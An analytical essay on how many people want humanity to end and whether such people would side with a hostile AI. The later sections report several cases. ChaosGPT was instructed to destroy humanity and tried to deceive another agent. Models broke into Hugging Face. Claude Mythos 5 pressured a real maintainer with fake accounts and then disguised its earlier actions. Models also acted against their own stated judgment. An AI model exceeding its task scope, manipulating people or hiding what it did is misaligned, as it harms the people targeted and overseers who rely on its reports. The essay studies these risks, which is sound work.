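| I fantasise about a disaster killing most of humanity so that a small group can start again | 17.4% |
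| I need chaos around me because it is boring when nothing happens | 15.2% |
| Society should be burned to the ground | 14.5% |
| I sometimes feel like destroying beautiful things | 13.6% |

None of these statements expresses a wish for humanity to end. The disaster in the third leaves survivors to begin again, as in Schwander's plan for eight couples to repopulate the Earth. Respondents also need only fantasise about the disaster to agree, so many people who enjoy films about the last survivors of a plague could agree without wanting one to happen.

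In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues gave the full questionnaire to 12,250 people in four countries, mostly in December 2018. They then used a statistical method to group people by their pattern of answers. The last column below shows each group's average response to the statement about the disaster, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as the midpoint.

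| Group | US | UK | Canada | Australia | Disaster statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low chaos | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Rebuilders | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% | 3.5 |
| Medium chaos | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% | 3.7 |
| High chaos | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% | 6.1 |

Rebuilders want to tear down institutions in the hope of something better, and on average they lean slightly against the fantasy of mass death. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* puts the share of Americans drawn to chaos at about 15 per cent, counting both rebuilders and the high-chaos group. The high-chaos figure of 5 per cent is more relevant for judging how many might want people dead.

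Even that figure is doubtful. The high-chaos group averaged between 5.7 and 6.6 on each of the seven statements, including one about getting a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries. Those scores could come from people who love destruction or from people who clicked the same box all the way down the page. Arceneaux and colleagues themselves had doubts about the medium-chaos group, because its members tended to choose the midpoint on other questionnaires too and, in the United States and Britain, tended to admit that they didn't take surveys seriously.

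Because some people agree with whatever is put to them, Petersen and colleagues added two statements in favour of order, with which a chaos-seeker should disagree. The distribution of scores hardly changed, but the added statements may be a poor check on the rest. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, tested a translation on 817 people and found that the two statements seemed to measure something else, a lack of desire for order. A person can be indifferent to law and order without wanting chaos.

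Bertrams and Krispenz also found that the original seven statements measured two things, enjoyment of destruction and a wish to rebuild, though people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. They point out that the concept does not primarily imply hatred of human beings, although it does involve accepting massive harm to them.

The scores have some meaning, since people with high scores were more willing to use illegal or violent means for political ends and more inclined to justify political violence. But careless answers can also produce this kind of correlation. Researchers who fail to exclude careless participants will often get false or inflated results, according to *Careless Responding*, an article in a psychology methods journal. When nearly everyone gives low answers to two questionnaires, a person who answers both at random gets a middling score on each, higher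 than most people's, and so appears to want chaos and approve of violence.

The theory behind the questionnaire is another reason not to count chaos-seekers as extinctionists. Petersen and colleagues think the mindset develops when people who crave status feel pushed aside by society and hope to rise in the disorder. Chaos-seekers, like the members of 764, need other people to look up to them. Arceneaux told Darrach that he and his colleagues developed the concept to explain why people share hostile rumours online, and that its connection with more visible political acts needed more thought.

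### Why most "yes" answers would be false

Even if a poll avoided all these ambiguities and asked people whether they wanted humanity to die out, some would say yes as a joke, by mistake or without reading the question. *Lizardman Constant in Surveys* describes such answers as a small but reliable share of responses to almost any survey, and argues that when a belief is rare enough, most or all of the people who claim to hold it may be giving false answers.

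Let $s$ be the share of people who sincerely want extinction and always say so, and $e$ the share of everyone else who say yes falsely. The proportion of "yes" answers that are false is

$$F = \frac{e(1-s)}{s + e(1-s)}$$

If one person in 10,000 sincerely wants humanity to end and one in 100 of the rest falsely claims to, a survey of a million people would get 100 sincere "yes" answers and 9,999 false ones. About 99 per cent of the "yes" answers would be false. The table keeps the rate of false answers at one in 100 and changes only the number of sincere extinctionists.

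| Sincere extinctionists | Share of the sample saying yes | Share of "yes" answers that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.00% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.10% | 90.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.99% | 49.7% |

The poll's headline figure would barely change if the true share of extinctionists rose a hundredfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Most surveys are also so small that they are unlikely to include any. If one person in 10,000 is a sincere extinctionist, a sample of 2,000 has an 82 per cent chance of containing none, but about 20 people in it would still falsely say yes. A researcher who then studied the age, politics and personality of those who said yes would mostly be describing people who were joking.

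A larger sample does not solve the problem, because the number of false answers grows with it. The pollster also cannot subtract the false answers without knowing their rate precisely. If the rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, that range is a hundred times as large as the group the pollster is trying to measure.

Asking the question again in different words helps more. If false answers to the two questions were independent, only about one person in 10,000 would falsely say yes to both, and half of those who said yes twice would be sincere. False answers are unlikely to be independent, though, since someone who says yes as a joke will probably do it again a few minutes later. It would be better to ask people why they want humanity to end, or whether they have ever acted on that belief.

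Littrell and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt some of their respondents' answers. In their survey, 7.2 per cent said they got news at least several times a week from 8Kun, an obscure message board associated with conspiracy theories. That would be about 19 million adults nationwide, which is hard to believe. People with a higher Need for Chaos were also more likely to admit sharing political information online that they believed to be false. Those who admitted this either knowingly spread falsehoods or answered the question untruthfully, and both are reasons to doubt their other answers.

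Surveys can also undercount extinctionists, because a sincere one may hide the belief from a stranger, especially after the Palm Springs bombing. Survey results therefore provide neither a firm minimum nor a firm maximum. They are good evidence that most people don't want humanity to end, but their estimates of how many do are very unreliable.

### Counting the movements

The number of people who join a movement, subscribe to its newsletter or post in its forum is a useful check on the surveys, because these people have done more than answer a question.

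The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement keeps no list of members. Knight counts anyone who agrees with its aim, and has suggested that there are millions of such people. Even after years of press coverage, though, few people wanted to hear from the movement regularly. Its mailing list had just under 400 subscribers in 1995 and about 230 in 2001. Those figures probably understate its present following, because they date from before most people used the internet daily.

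Two figures on the size of efilism seem to conflict. Torres wrote in Truthdig in 2025 that it had "perhaps a few hundred" adherents, but did not explain the estimate. The efilist forum that Reddit banned in May 2025 had more than 12,000 members. If there were 300 efilists and all of them belonged to the forum, about one member in 40 was an efilist.

Joining a Reddit forum takes one click, and people who lose interest often never leave. The members of a forum about ending all life would include opponents who came to argue, people who found it morbidly interesting, journalists, researchers, and people in despair who came mainly for company. Some people have several accounts. In most large online communities, only a small minority ever post, and a common rule of thumb is that about one member in 100 writes most of the posts, which would be around 120 people in this forum.

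Forum membership can also undercount adherents, since some will never have used Reddit or will have read the posts without joining, and efilists who don't speak English may meet elsewhere. Torres's figure may therefore be too low, but the forum's membership is not a good reason to multiply it by 40.

Antinatalists are far more numerous. Reddit's main antinatalist forum had more than 200,000 members by 2025. But antinatalists don't necessarily want humanity to end, and the forum also attracts people who just don't want children or who are angry with their parents. Few members seem keen to do more than post. When Daniel Park called for a meeting, nobody publicly answered.

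The ecological groups, such as the Gaia Liberation Front and the Church of Euthanasia, add hardly anyone.

Known attackers are fewer still, at most four named men: Bartkus, his alleged helper Park, and the two men convicted over bombs that ITS claimed in Chile and Edinburgh. The convictions don't establish that either of those two wanted humanity to end. The founders of RISE don't count, because they planned to leave survivors. The FBI's cases of nihilistic violent extremism may include a few more, but nobody has identified them.

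How dangerous the movement looks depends heavily on whom one counts as a member. Two violent men would be one in 150 among 300 efilists, one in 6,000 among the efilist forum's 12,000 members, and one in 100,000 among the antinatalist forum's 200,000 members.

### A range

These traces support only rough estimates, and the opinion, the commitment and the willingness to use violence each need a separate one.

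| People worldwide who | Rough number |
|---|---|
| Sincerely think human extinction would be good | 600,000 to 60 million |
| Are committed enough to take part in a movement for it | 3,000 to 100,000 |
| Would use violence to bring it about | A few dozen to a few thousand |

The estimate for the opinion assumes that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 of the world's roughly 6 billion adults hold it. Surveys can't rule out the upper figure, and the British rankings left about 7 percentage points for unusual opinions of all kinds. Most of these people would probably never mention the idea unless asked.

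The lower estimate of committed people is the sum of a few hundred efilists, a few hundred active supporters of voluntary extinction and 1 per cent of the antinatalist forum's members (2,000 people). The upper estimate assumes that 10 per cent of the forum's members (20,000 people) want extinction and take the idea seriously, and multiplies this by five to include other languages and websites, giving 100,000. Both percentages and the multiplier are guesses. The number of committed people is still a better starting point for $N$, the number of people who want humanity to end, than the number who hold the opinion idly, because someone who has never looked for others who agree is unlikely to take risks for the idea. Nearly all of the committed people reject violence.

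The lower estimate of extinctionists who would use violence starts from the four named men and allows for others whom the police never caught or who never got as far as an attack. The upper estimate comes from Bostrom's guess that the apocalyptic residual is one person in a million, or about 8,000 people. He included extortionists and people seeking revenge, so if his guess is about right, there are fewer than 8,000 violent extinctionists.

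The weakest assumption is that people willing to use violence leave some trace. Bartkus and Park escaped notice until the bombing. Counts of attackers miss anyone who would help to end humanity but has never had the materials, a partner or a workable plan. If the means became easier to get, the number of attackers could rise even if the number of extinctionists did not.

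## Whether an AI that outlives humanity would serve their aims

Guy Bartkus wanted all sentient life to end, but with a car and a garage he lacked the power to bring that about. A superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people in nearly every kind of thinking, might have that power. Unlike a bomb or a virus, it would also have aims of its own and would still exist after humanity was gone. Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Anti-Humanity Thought*, an unsigned survey of pro-extinction thinkers, lists engineered pathogens and runaway nanotechnology as threats too, but singles out unsafe superintelligence as a "thornier question" for some of those thinkers. An extinctionist deciding whether to side with such an AI would have to consider how it would end humanity and what it would do afterwards.

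### Dying out and being gone

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks whether such an extinction would be bad, and if so why. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows, much as dying differs from being dead. A person may fear a painful death without fearing nonexistence, or may fear both.

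Nearly everyone, including most people who want humanity to end, agrees that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. Torres describes three positions that share this view but differ on whether Being Extinct also matters.

| Position | What counts | If an AI killed everyone | If an AI persuaded everyone not to have children |
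|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Only how people die out | Very bad | Not bad |
| Further-loss | How people die out, and what the world loses afterwards | Very bad, often mainly because of what would never exist | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | How people die out, and the benefit of their being gone | Very bad while it happened, better once it was over | Very good |

On most versions of all three positions, a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week gets worse with every death until the last. At that point, equivalence theorists think it stops getting worse, because nobody is left to be harmed. Further-loss theorists think it becomes much worse, because everything that future people would have enjoyed, made or discovered is lost too. Pro-extinctionists think things improve, though not all of them think the result is good. Knutsson, for example, considers an empty world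 the best possible one, but not a good one.

Torres, who leans towards the equivalence view and doubts that a superintelligence would kill everyone, concludes that most pro-extinctionists would want to prevent an AI from slaughtering humanity. This is a deduction from their doctrines, but a sound one. Knight, Benatar and Häyry all reject extinction by killing, and a hostile AI by definition acts against people. Most people committed enough to take part in a movement for extinction share their objection, so they have a reason to refuse to help before considering what the AI would do with the Earth.

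Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years. If it used honest arguments, it would not be acting against anyone, so it would not be hostile, and peaceful extinctionists could consistently support it. If it manipulated people, Häyry at least would object.

In Torres's violent scenario, the AI outlives humanity and uses the atoms in human bodies for its own goals. Torres says pro-extinctionists would see this world as an improvement because human misery and the damage humans do to nature would end. But the AI might cause misery and damage too. Torres's essay for Truthdig distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it disappears without leaving successors such as superintelligent AIs. Torres thinks that efilists, negative utilitarians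 and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement all want final extinction.

Whether an extinctionist would object to an AI that outlives humanity depends on why they want humanity to end. An efilist would need to know whether the AI could suffer, and an ecological extinctionist how much of the Earth it would use.

### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has described an AI that would want humanity to end for much the same reasons as antinatalists do. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), he imagines a superintelligence that is better than people at both science and moral reasoning, and that fully respects their interests and the values they gave it. It studies conscious creatures and finds that their lives contain far more suffering and frustration than they notice, because they evolved to deceive themselves.

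The AI also finds that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks. People acknowledge this when they think it more pressing to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier. The AI infers that people value reducing suffering even more than they realise. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be best for future conscious beings never to exist, and it "decides to act benevolently".

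Metzinger doesn't specify what the AI does next, but he has a peaceful ending in mind. He still expects that people would immediately declare war on it because of what he calls existence bias, a tendency to do almost anything to keep living, whether or not that is in one's interest.

Many warnings about AI concern systems whose goals conflict with human values, or that carry out their instructions in ways nobody foresaw. Metzinger wanted to show that an AI could conceivably reach an antinatalist conclusion without either fault, and to make people think harder about their own moral intuitions. He did not predict that the scenario would happen or give it a probability. He accepted that his premise about suffering might be false. People might even make it false, perhaps with the AI's help in changing their brains, though wild animals would still suffer.

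Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, objects that the scenario leaves out how the AI learned ethics. Gloor wrote the reply for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that looks for ways to reduce suffering. If the AI inferred people's values from their choices, it would never discover an existence bias, because it would take their choice to go on living as evidence that they valued life. If it tried to work out what better-informed and more consistent people would want, it could resolve their conflicting wishes in many ways, and its designers would have to choose one. The AI could reach Metzinger's conclusion only if the designers had allowed for an answer that most people would fight. This is a good objection, and it means an antinatalist could not treat the AI's verdict as independent confirmation of their view.

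No leading figure in antinatalism or efilism is known to have used the essay as a reason to side with an AI. Torres cites it only as a parallel to the superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children. Gloor, who thinks reducing suffering is extremely important, wants plans for AI to have the broadest possible support, which would most probably rule out universal antinatalism.

Metzinger also remarks that a fully rational superintelligence would have no difficulty ending its own existence if it saw good reason to. Such an AI could bring about final extinction. But most aims would give an AI a reason to keep itself running, so an extinctionist could not expect a hostile AI to switch itself off when it had finished.

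### Room for other species

Ecological extinctionists who accept killing would need an AI that removed people and left the rest of nature alone. CK, who speaks for the Church of Euthanasia, discusses this possibility with ChatGPT in *The Steward Who Refuses the Throne* (2025), asking whether a superintelligence could share the planet with other species, since they "were here first, are blameless, and have a right to exist". CK presumes that a superintelligence could use few resources and sees no reason it would need as much power as today's AI systems.

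ChatGPT agreed, and described a guardian that would preserve ecosystems while restraining or dismantling destructive human systems. Its agreement is not evidence that such an AI is likely. CK had already wondered whether ChatGPT was telling stories of heroically disobedient AI because CK wanted to hear them.

Part of the idea is plausible. Farming takes up close to half of the world's habitable land, and machines don't eat. An AI that got by on the power stations and data centres that already exist would leave far more room for forests than people do. The trouble is growth. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and roughly 100,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth's surface. If an AI started at 20 terawatts and used 3 per cent more each year, it would need the equivalent of all that sunlight within 300 years:

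$$20 \times 1.03^{t} = 100{,}000 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \approx 288 \text{ years}$$

An ecological extinctionist would therefore have to believe that the AI's demand for resources would level off, or that it would move its industry into space before covering much of the Earth. Torres says in Truthdig that the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement similarly worries that intelligent successors might continue the destruction humans began.

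An AI that cared about suffering could be even worse for ecological extinctionists. CK points out that life evolved through predation, so an AI trying to minimise harm might have to eliminate biology altogether. An efilist might welcome such an AI for the same reason that an ecological extinctionist would fight it. No AI could serve both groups' aims, but it might tell each group that it would serve theirs.

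### An end to all feeling

Efilists could use an AI that outlives humanity to keep sentient life from returning, which people could not do for them. Ending sentient life once is not enough for efilists, because simpler organisms might evolve feelings again, and human guards would have to keep having children. According to Zero Contradictions, in *Efilism*, an unfinished draft by a Wikipedia user, efilists therefore want plants and bacteria gone as well. The draft quotes Mosher's hope that the last generation of people would "gracefully disinfect the planet". A machine that felt nothing could do that and then watch for life's return. Some extinctionists have already suggested leaving an AI to keep watch, and they hope advanced AI will help them work out how to end life in the first place.

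An AI that outlived humanity would serve the aims of the Pro Extinction Movement, which began in 2024, only if it also ended animal life. *Extinctionism*, a text by an activist in the group, lists those whose suffering the movement wants to abolish as animals, potential life elsewhere in the universe "and finally humans". Until then, the movement wants humanity to be strong and healthy so that it can carry out the project. An AI that exterminated people and ignored animals would leave most of the suffering in place and remove the only species that might have ended it.

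The AI would also have to feel nothing and create no other minds that could suffer. Beckers summarises the idea that a truly intelligent AI would become conscious, and so capable of emotions. Metzinger has long argued against even risking the creation of artificial consciousness. He defines the smallest unit of suffering as any moment in which a conscious system has an unpleasant experience and identifies with it, and he warns that copying such a system could dramatically multiply these moments. Because no reliable test exists for whether a machine feels anything, an efilist would have to take the AI's word for it, and an AI that wanted the efilist's help would have every reason to say it felt nothing.

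*Extinctionism* argues that even in a world that had abolished suffering, potential victims would matter more than everyone's pleasure as long as there was any risk of suffering returning. Someone who applies that standard to human life cannot consistently leave the universe to a machine that might suffer.

If the AI spread into space, it could take suffering to places that had none. If it felt nothing and shared the efilists' aim, it could instead end suffering that humans would never have reached. But an AI can be hostile to humanity for many reasons, and very few would lead it to sterilise the universe and then do nothing else.

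### The negative utilitarian's gamble

A negative utilitarian doesn't need to be sure what the AI would do. They would help if they expected it to lead to less suffering in total than human survival would. Suppose the future will contain 100 units of suffering if humanity survives, counting both people and animals. If a hostile AI wins, there is a 99 per cent chance that it ends all sentient life at once and never suffers itself, and a 1 per cent chance that it creates vast numbers of suffering minds, adding up to 100,000 units. The expected suffering if it wins is

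$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

The expected suffering is ten times what it would be if humanity survived, even though the AI would almost certainly do exactly what the negative utilitarian wanted. Helping would make sense only if the chance of the bad outcome were below one in a thousand. A single helper might make the AI only slightly more likely to win, but even a slight increase would add to the expected suffering.

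People might also spread through space and create suffering minds, which could reverse the result. If the chance of that were 2 per cent and the amount of suffering were the same 100,000 units, human survival would lead to an expected 2,098 units and the AI would look like the better option. The choice therefore depends on whether people or a hostile AI would be more likely to cause suffering on that scale. Nobody has good evidence about either probability, so a negative utilitarian could reach almost any conclusion by adjusting them.

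Several writers who prioritize reducing suffering favor caution. Gloor wants a path on which small mistakes could not make the world much worse than if nobody had tried to create an excellent future. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that smarter-than-human AI would plausibly be better than people at preserving itself and its goals, which is a reason to influence those goals early and install safety precautions. *When has the world ever been net positive*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes misaligned AI among the ways suffering could come to dominate the future, but rejects ending the world on purpose.

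These writers belong to a community that has thought about AI for years, and they don't advocate extinction. Their caution is good evidence that concern about suffering doesn't have to lead someone to help a hostile AI. It is weaker evidence about a loner who adopted negative utilitarianism after watching a few videos and has nobody to point out the risk of making things worse.

### Believers and nihilists

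Apocalyptic groups usually expect the chosen to survive. An AI that killed everyone would kill them too, so it could serve such a group only if its members expected to live on in some other form. Believers who leave the end of the world to God have no reason to help a machine bring it about.

A group might, however, decide that the AI was God's instrument, or was itself divine. The AI's real aims would then hardly matter to them, because they could interpret whatever it did as part of a divine plan. They might know that it meant to kill everyone and still be badly mistaken about what it was, so they would be somewhere between allies and dupes. No group is known to have helped an AI against humanity for this reason.

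Nihilists have the fewest requirements for what should remain after humanity. A person who wants only destruction doesn't care whether machines, animals or nothing at all survives. But most known members of networks like 764 want status or an audience, so human extinction would serve only the few members who hate people and don't need anyone to watch.

Zero Contradictions quotes a video attributed to the man who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School. The speaker says he would oppose life even in a paradise without suffering, because what he really hates is value. Someone with this view might also object to an AI that pursued its own goals, since it would have values too.

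### What extinctionists have said about AI

Hardly any extinctionists have said publicly whether they would want a hostile AI to win. The few relevant statements come from individuals writing online, and none comes from anyone known to have used violence to try to bring about extinction.

People with extinctionist sympathies who speak well of AI see it as a tool or as a moral superior. The extinctionists who would leave a machine to keep watch imagine it carrying out their project. CK considers humanity "too stupid to run a planet" and is "counting on" the possibility of an AI that is more ethical than humans. On CK's blog, CK calls AI systems "synthetic persons" and forbids prejudice against them. Of all the people with extinctionist sympathies who have written about AI, CK might seem the most likely to take its side.

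Yet CK turned against the idea once it involved force, objecting that a superintelligence that imposed its plans on humanity would be totalitarian, and as much a failure as the destruction of nature. If only a superintelligent dictator could captain the ship, CK wrote, "maybe it's better to let the ship sink". According to CK, the church supports open societies, and it asks people not to procreate but otherwise leaves them free.

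The church's journal has softened too. *Snuff It 5* describes a "post-antihuman" church that pities people instead of hating them, partly because their civilisation makes them "so interesting and worth saving". These statements are good evidence of the views of one small group of artists, but they are little help in judging people who don't think extinction requires consent.

Others seem indifferent. *Extinctionism* discusses AI mainly as a debating aid. It reports that ChatGPT usually agreed with extinctionists until new guardrails stopped it, but can still supply "brilliant takes" on the subject. Les Knight has no widely known position on AI. Bartkus used a chatbot to research explosives, but there is no public sign that he hoped an AI would take over. This silence is weak evidence of indifference, because Knight, Benatar and the Gaia Liberation Front set out their views long before anyone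 could talk to a capable AI.

### People who would not check

This assumes that people would compare what an AI would do with what they want, which someone in despair may not do. If Bartkus was willing to die for an attack that did so little for his doctrine, he might also have helped an AI without working out whether it would suffer or spread through space.

Extinctionists know people like this. *Extinctionism* acknowledges that some are drawn to the movement because they like extreme ideas or "selfishly want to see the world destroyed". Amanda Sukenick, a prominent efilist, has said that she has had to "talk people down" from killing at random, according to Zero Contradictions. Some extinctionists also insist that nothing could be more painful than life, which would leave them no reason to worry that an AI might make things worse.

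This is a serious objection, and a despairing person may be a likelier ally than a consistent believer in any of the doctrines. Some despairing people are also patient enough to be useful. Park allegedly began buying the explosive chemical more than two years before the bombing. But despair does not remove every obstacle, because many people in despair want their own suffering to stop and have no wish to hurt anyone. Someone who helps without ever learning what the AI intends is a dupe, even if they help willingly. A person who knew, helped anyway and no longer cared what came afterwards would have a nihilistic motive, even if they still called themselves an efilist.

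The table lists what each group would need from a hostile AI that survived humanity, and separates people who reject killing from those who accept it.

| Group | What the AI would have to do | Would it serve their aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Antinatalists and voluntary extinctionists who reject killing | End humanity only through people's free choices | No, because a hostile AI acts against people |
| Ecological extinctionists who accept killing | Kill only humans, then limit its use of land, energy and materials | Only if its demands stopped growing |
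| Efilists who accept killing | End animal life too, feel nothing, create no minds that feel and stop life from returning | Possibly, but they could not verify it |
| Strict negative utilitarians | Cause less expected suffering than humanity would | Depends on guesses about unlikely but enormous harms |
| Anti-technology extremists | Destroy industry and then fail itself | Very unlikely |
| Apocalyptic groups | Spare the chosen, or seem to be a divine agent | Rarely, and usually only through a mistake about what it is |
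| Nihilists who want status | Leave people alive to admire them | No |
| Nihilists who want only destruction | Kill people | Yes |
| People in despair, whatever their doctrine | Perhaps nothing beyond promising an end | Often not, but they may help without checking |

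## How an extinctionist and an AI could come together

Someone willing to help a hostile AI would still have to come into contact with one. They could give an ordinary AI system the goal of destroying humanity, they could offer their help to a system that was already hostile, or a hostile system could seek them out. So far people have publicly tried only the first, and the best-known attempt seemed to be motivated more by entertainment than by extinctionist beliefs.

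### Giving an AI the goal

In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT with Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model divide a goal into smaller tasks and work through them by itself. According to The Decoder, the user told it to act as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its goals were to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, manipulate people and become immortal. The user ran it in "continuous" mode so that it would keep going until it succeeded.

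Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. Later it started a second AI agent to do more research, but that agent answered that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive it into helping, failed, and went back to searching the web. When Vice published its article, the project had produced two tweets on an account with 19 followers. Harrison Dupré's *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic* reports that the program later switched to a new plan. ChaosGPT is not known to have harmed anyone.

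One of ChaosGPT's tweets called human beings destructive and selfish and said "we" must eliminate them before they did more harm to the planet. The Gaia Liberation Front makes much the same argument. ChaosGPT was therefore also a first, weak attempt by an AI to find human sympathisers, though no extinctionist is known to have answered.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the program failed because it could not make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. The model behind it was also weak. The Decoder reports that it was GPT-3.5, whereas Auto-GPT's makers, quoted by IFLScience, described their program as driven by the stronger GPT-4.

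Agents in 2026 have the first two abilities to a far greater degree than ChaosGPT did. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to solve hard tasks. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 kept up a campaign against real people for much of 25 to 28 July. When someone publicly challenged its malicious code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The evidence that agents can survive and spread is weaker. None of the agents in that test tried to break out of its test environment, though one left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

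ChaosGPT also depended on OpenAI, which could have cut off its access at any time. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines, where its developer can't watch it or switch it off. The best of these models are only some months behind the best closed ones. Someone who can start a rogue agent this way is still a long way from ending humanity, because the people defending against it would have stronger models, and running a very capable model for weeks takes expensive hardware.

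A believer with firm doctrines would be better suited to giving an AI its goal than to joining one that already had its own. An efilist could ask for the end of all sentient life, and a negative utilitarian for the least possible suffering, without having to guess what the AI wanted. But they couldn't be sure the system would do as they asked. For example, Mythos 5 was trying to solve the puzzle AISI had set it, but chose methods that nobody had approved.

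A person who gives an AI a goal hostile to humanity is misusing a tool, at least at first. ChaosGPT had no such goal until its user typed one in, and the user could close the program. The user would have become an ally only if the system had kept pursuing the goal outside anyone's control and the user had kept helping it. The motive need not be extinctionist. The Decoder called the project a macabre or entertaining experiment, depending on one's point of view, and nothing public suggests that its creator wanted humanity to end. Many more people would do this for attention or out of curiosity than from conviction, so the number of extinctionists is a poor predictor of how often it will happen.

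### Volunteering to a hostile AI

No AI is publicly known to have set out to harm humanity, so a would-be volunteer has no known system to approach. If such a system existed, it would have good reason to hide. An account announcing a plan to wipe out humanity would more likely belong to a prankster, a fraudster, an undercover police officer or someone running a bot like ChaosGPT.

As with survey answers about extinction, false cases would far outnumber true ones. If one such account in 10,000 were genuine, a test that caught 99 out of 100 impostors would still leave the volunteer with about 100 impostors for each genuine account.

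Someone who mistook the incidents of 2026 for the start of a war on humanity would still have found them hard to join. AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of noticing the malicious code on 28 July, and the public only heard about them in August. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research system that OpenAI used only internally. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to pressure saw a set of invented people, as a sympathiser in the same position would have.

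A volunteer would also have to reach the right system. A widely used model runs in many conversations at once, and the copy that answers a volunteer would normally have no access to what other copies were doing. The company that runs the model may also read the conversation. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* recounts that OpenAI staff flagged a user in Canada for using ChatGPT in ways linked to potential violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, and months later the user allegedly carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. A volunteer who used a commercial chatbot would therefore risk discovery, though discovery might not stop them.

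An extinctionist and an AI are more likely to meet on the open internet. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. A person could have read and answered those messages, but they concerned a hacking exercise and gave an extinctionist no reason to join.

A volunteer who found the system would then have to decide whether to believe it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far a model's answers predict its actions. The researchers returned to the moment in the AISI incident when Mythos 5, relying on a written summary of its earlier work, was about to submit the malicious code. They added to the summary as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had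 nothing to do with the test. They then separately let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access and asked it directly about what it was doing.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. With all 16 additions, it kept attacking in every run. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models tested also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would hurt real people.

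This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, and think that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. The result does not show that the models were lying. Whatever the cause, an efilist volunteer who asked a system whether it would create minds that suffer might get an honest-sounding "no" that predicted very little about what it later did.

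The AI would have just as much trouble trusting the volunteer. A safety tester might invent a stranger who offers to help destroy humanity, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. A hostile system that was equally suspicious might ignore even a sincere extinctionist.

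### When the AI does the looking

An AI system looking for human helpers could choose whom to approach and what to tell them. In October, AISI (2026) analysed the fake accounts that Mythos 5 used against a software maintainer. The case is evidence that AI systems can try to influence people without being prompted to. The model researched the project's maintainers first, but it chose its target because that person controlled the code, regardless of their views on humanity, and the maintainer refused.

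An AI would find extinctionists more easily than most kinds of accomplice, because many of them write about their beliefs in public. Nobody publicly answered Daniel Park's call for a meeting, but a program that read his antinatalist forum could have replied.

An AI's ability to influence such a person is harder to judge. The best-documented case of a chatbot and a would-be killer is Jaswant Singh Chail's. Police arrested him in the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had a loaded crossbow and told an officer that he was there to kill the Queen. On 2 December he had joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, and made one called Sarai. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out Chail's conversations with Sarai in enough detail to compare them with his preparations for the attack.

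| Date | What Chail did |
|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Conceived the plan, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre |
| March 2021 | Applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police, partly to get close to the royal family |
| 9 November | Bought the crossbow |
| 2 December | Joined Replika |
| 5 December | Told the chatbot he was an assassin |
| 11 December | Told it he would probably die; it answered that his purpose was to live |
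| 22 December | Asked whether he could act sooner than planned; it reassured him |
| 25 December | Entered the castle grounds, then gave himself up |

Chail had the idea and the weapon before he first used the chatbot, so it did not recruit him, but it may have strengthened his resolve. One psychiatrist thought that Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. Chail expected to be united with Sarai, the chatbot, after death and called that quite a big motive.

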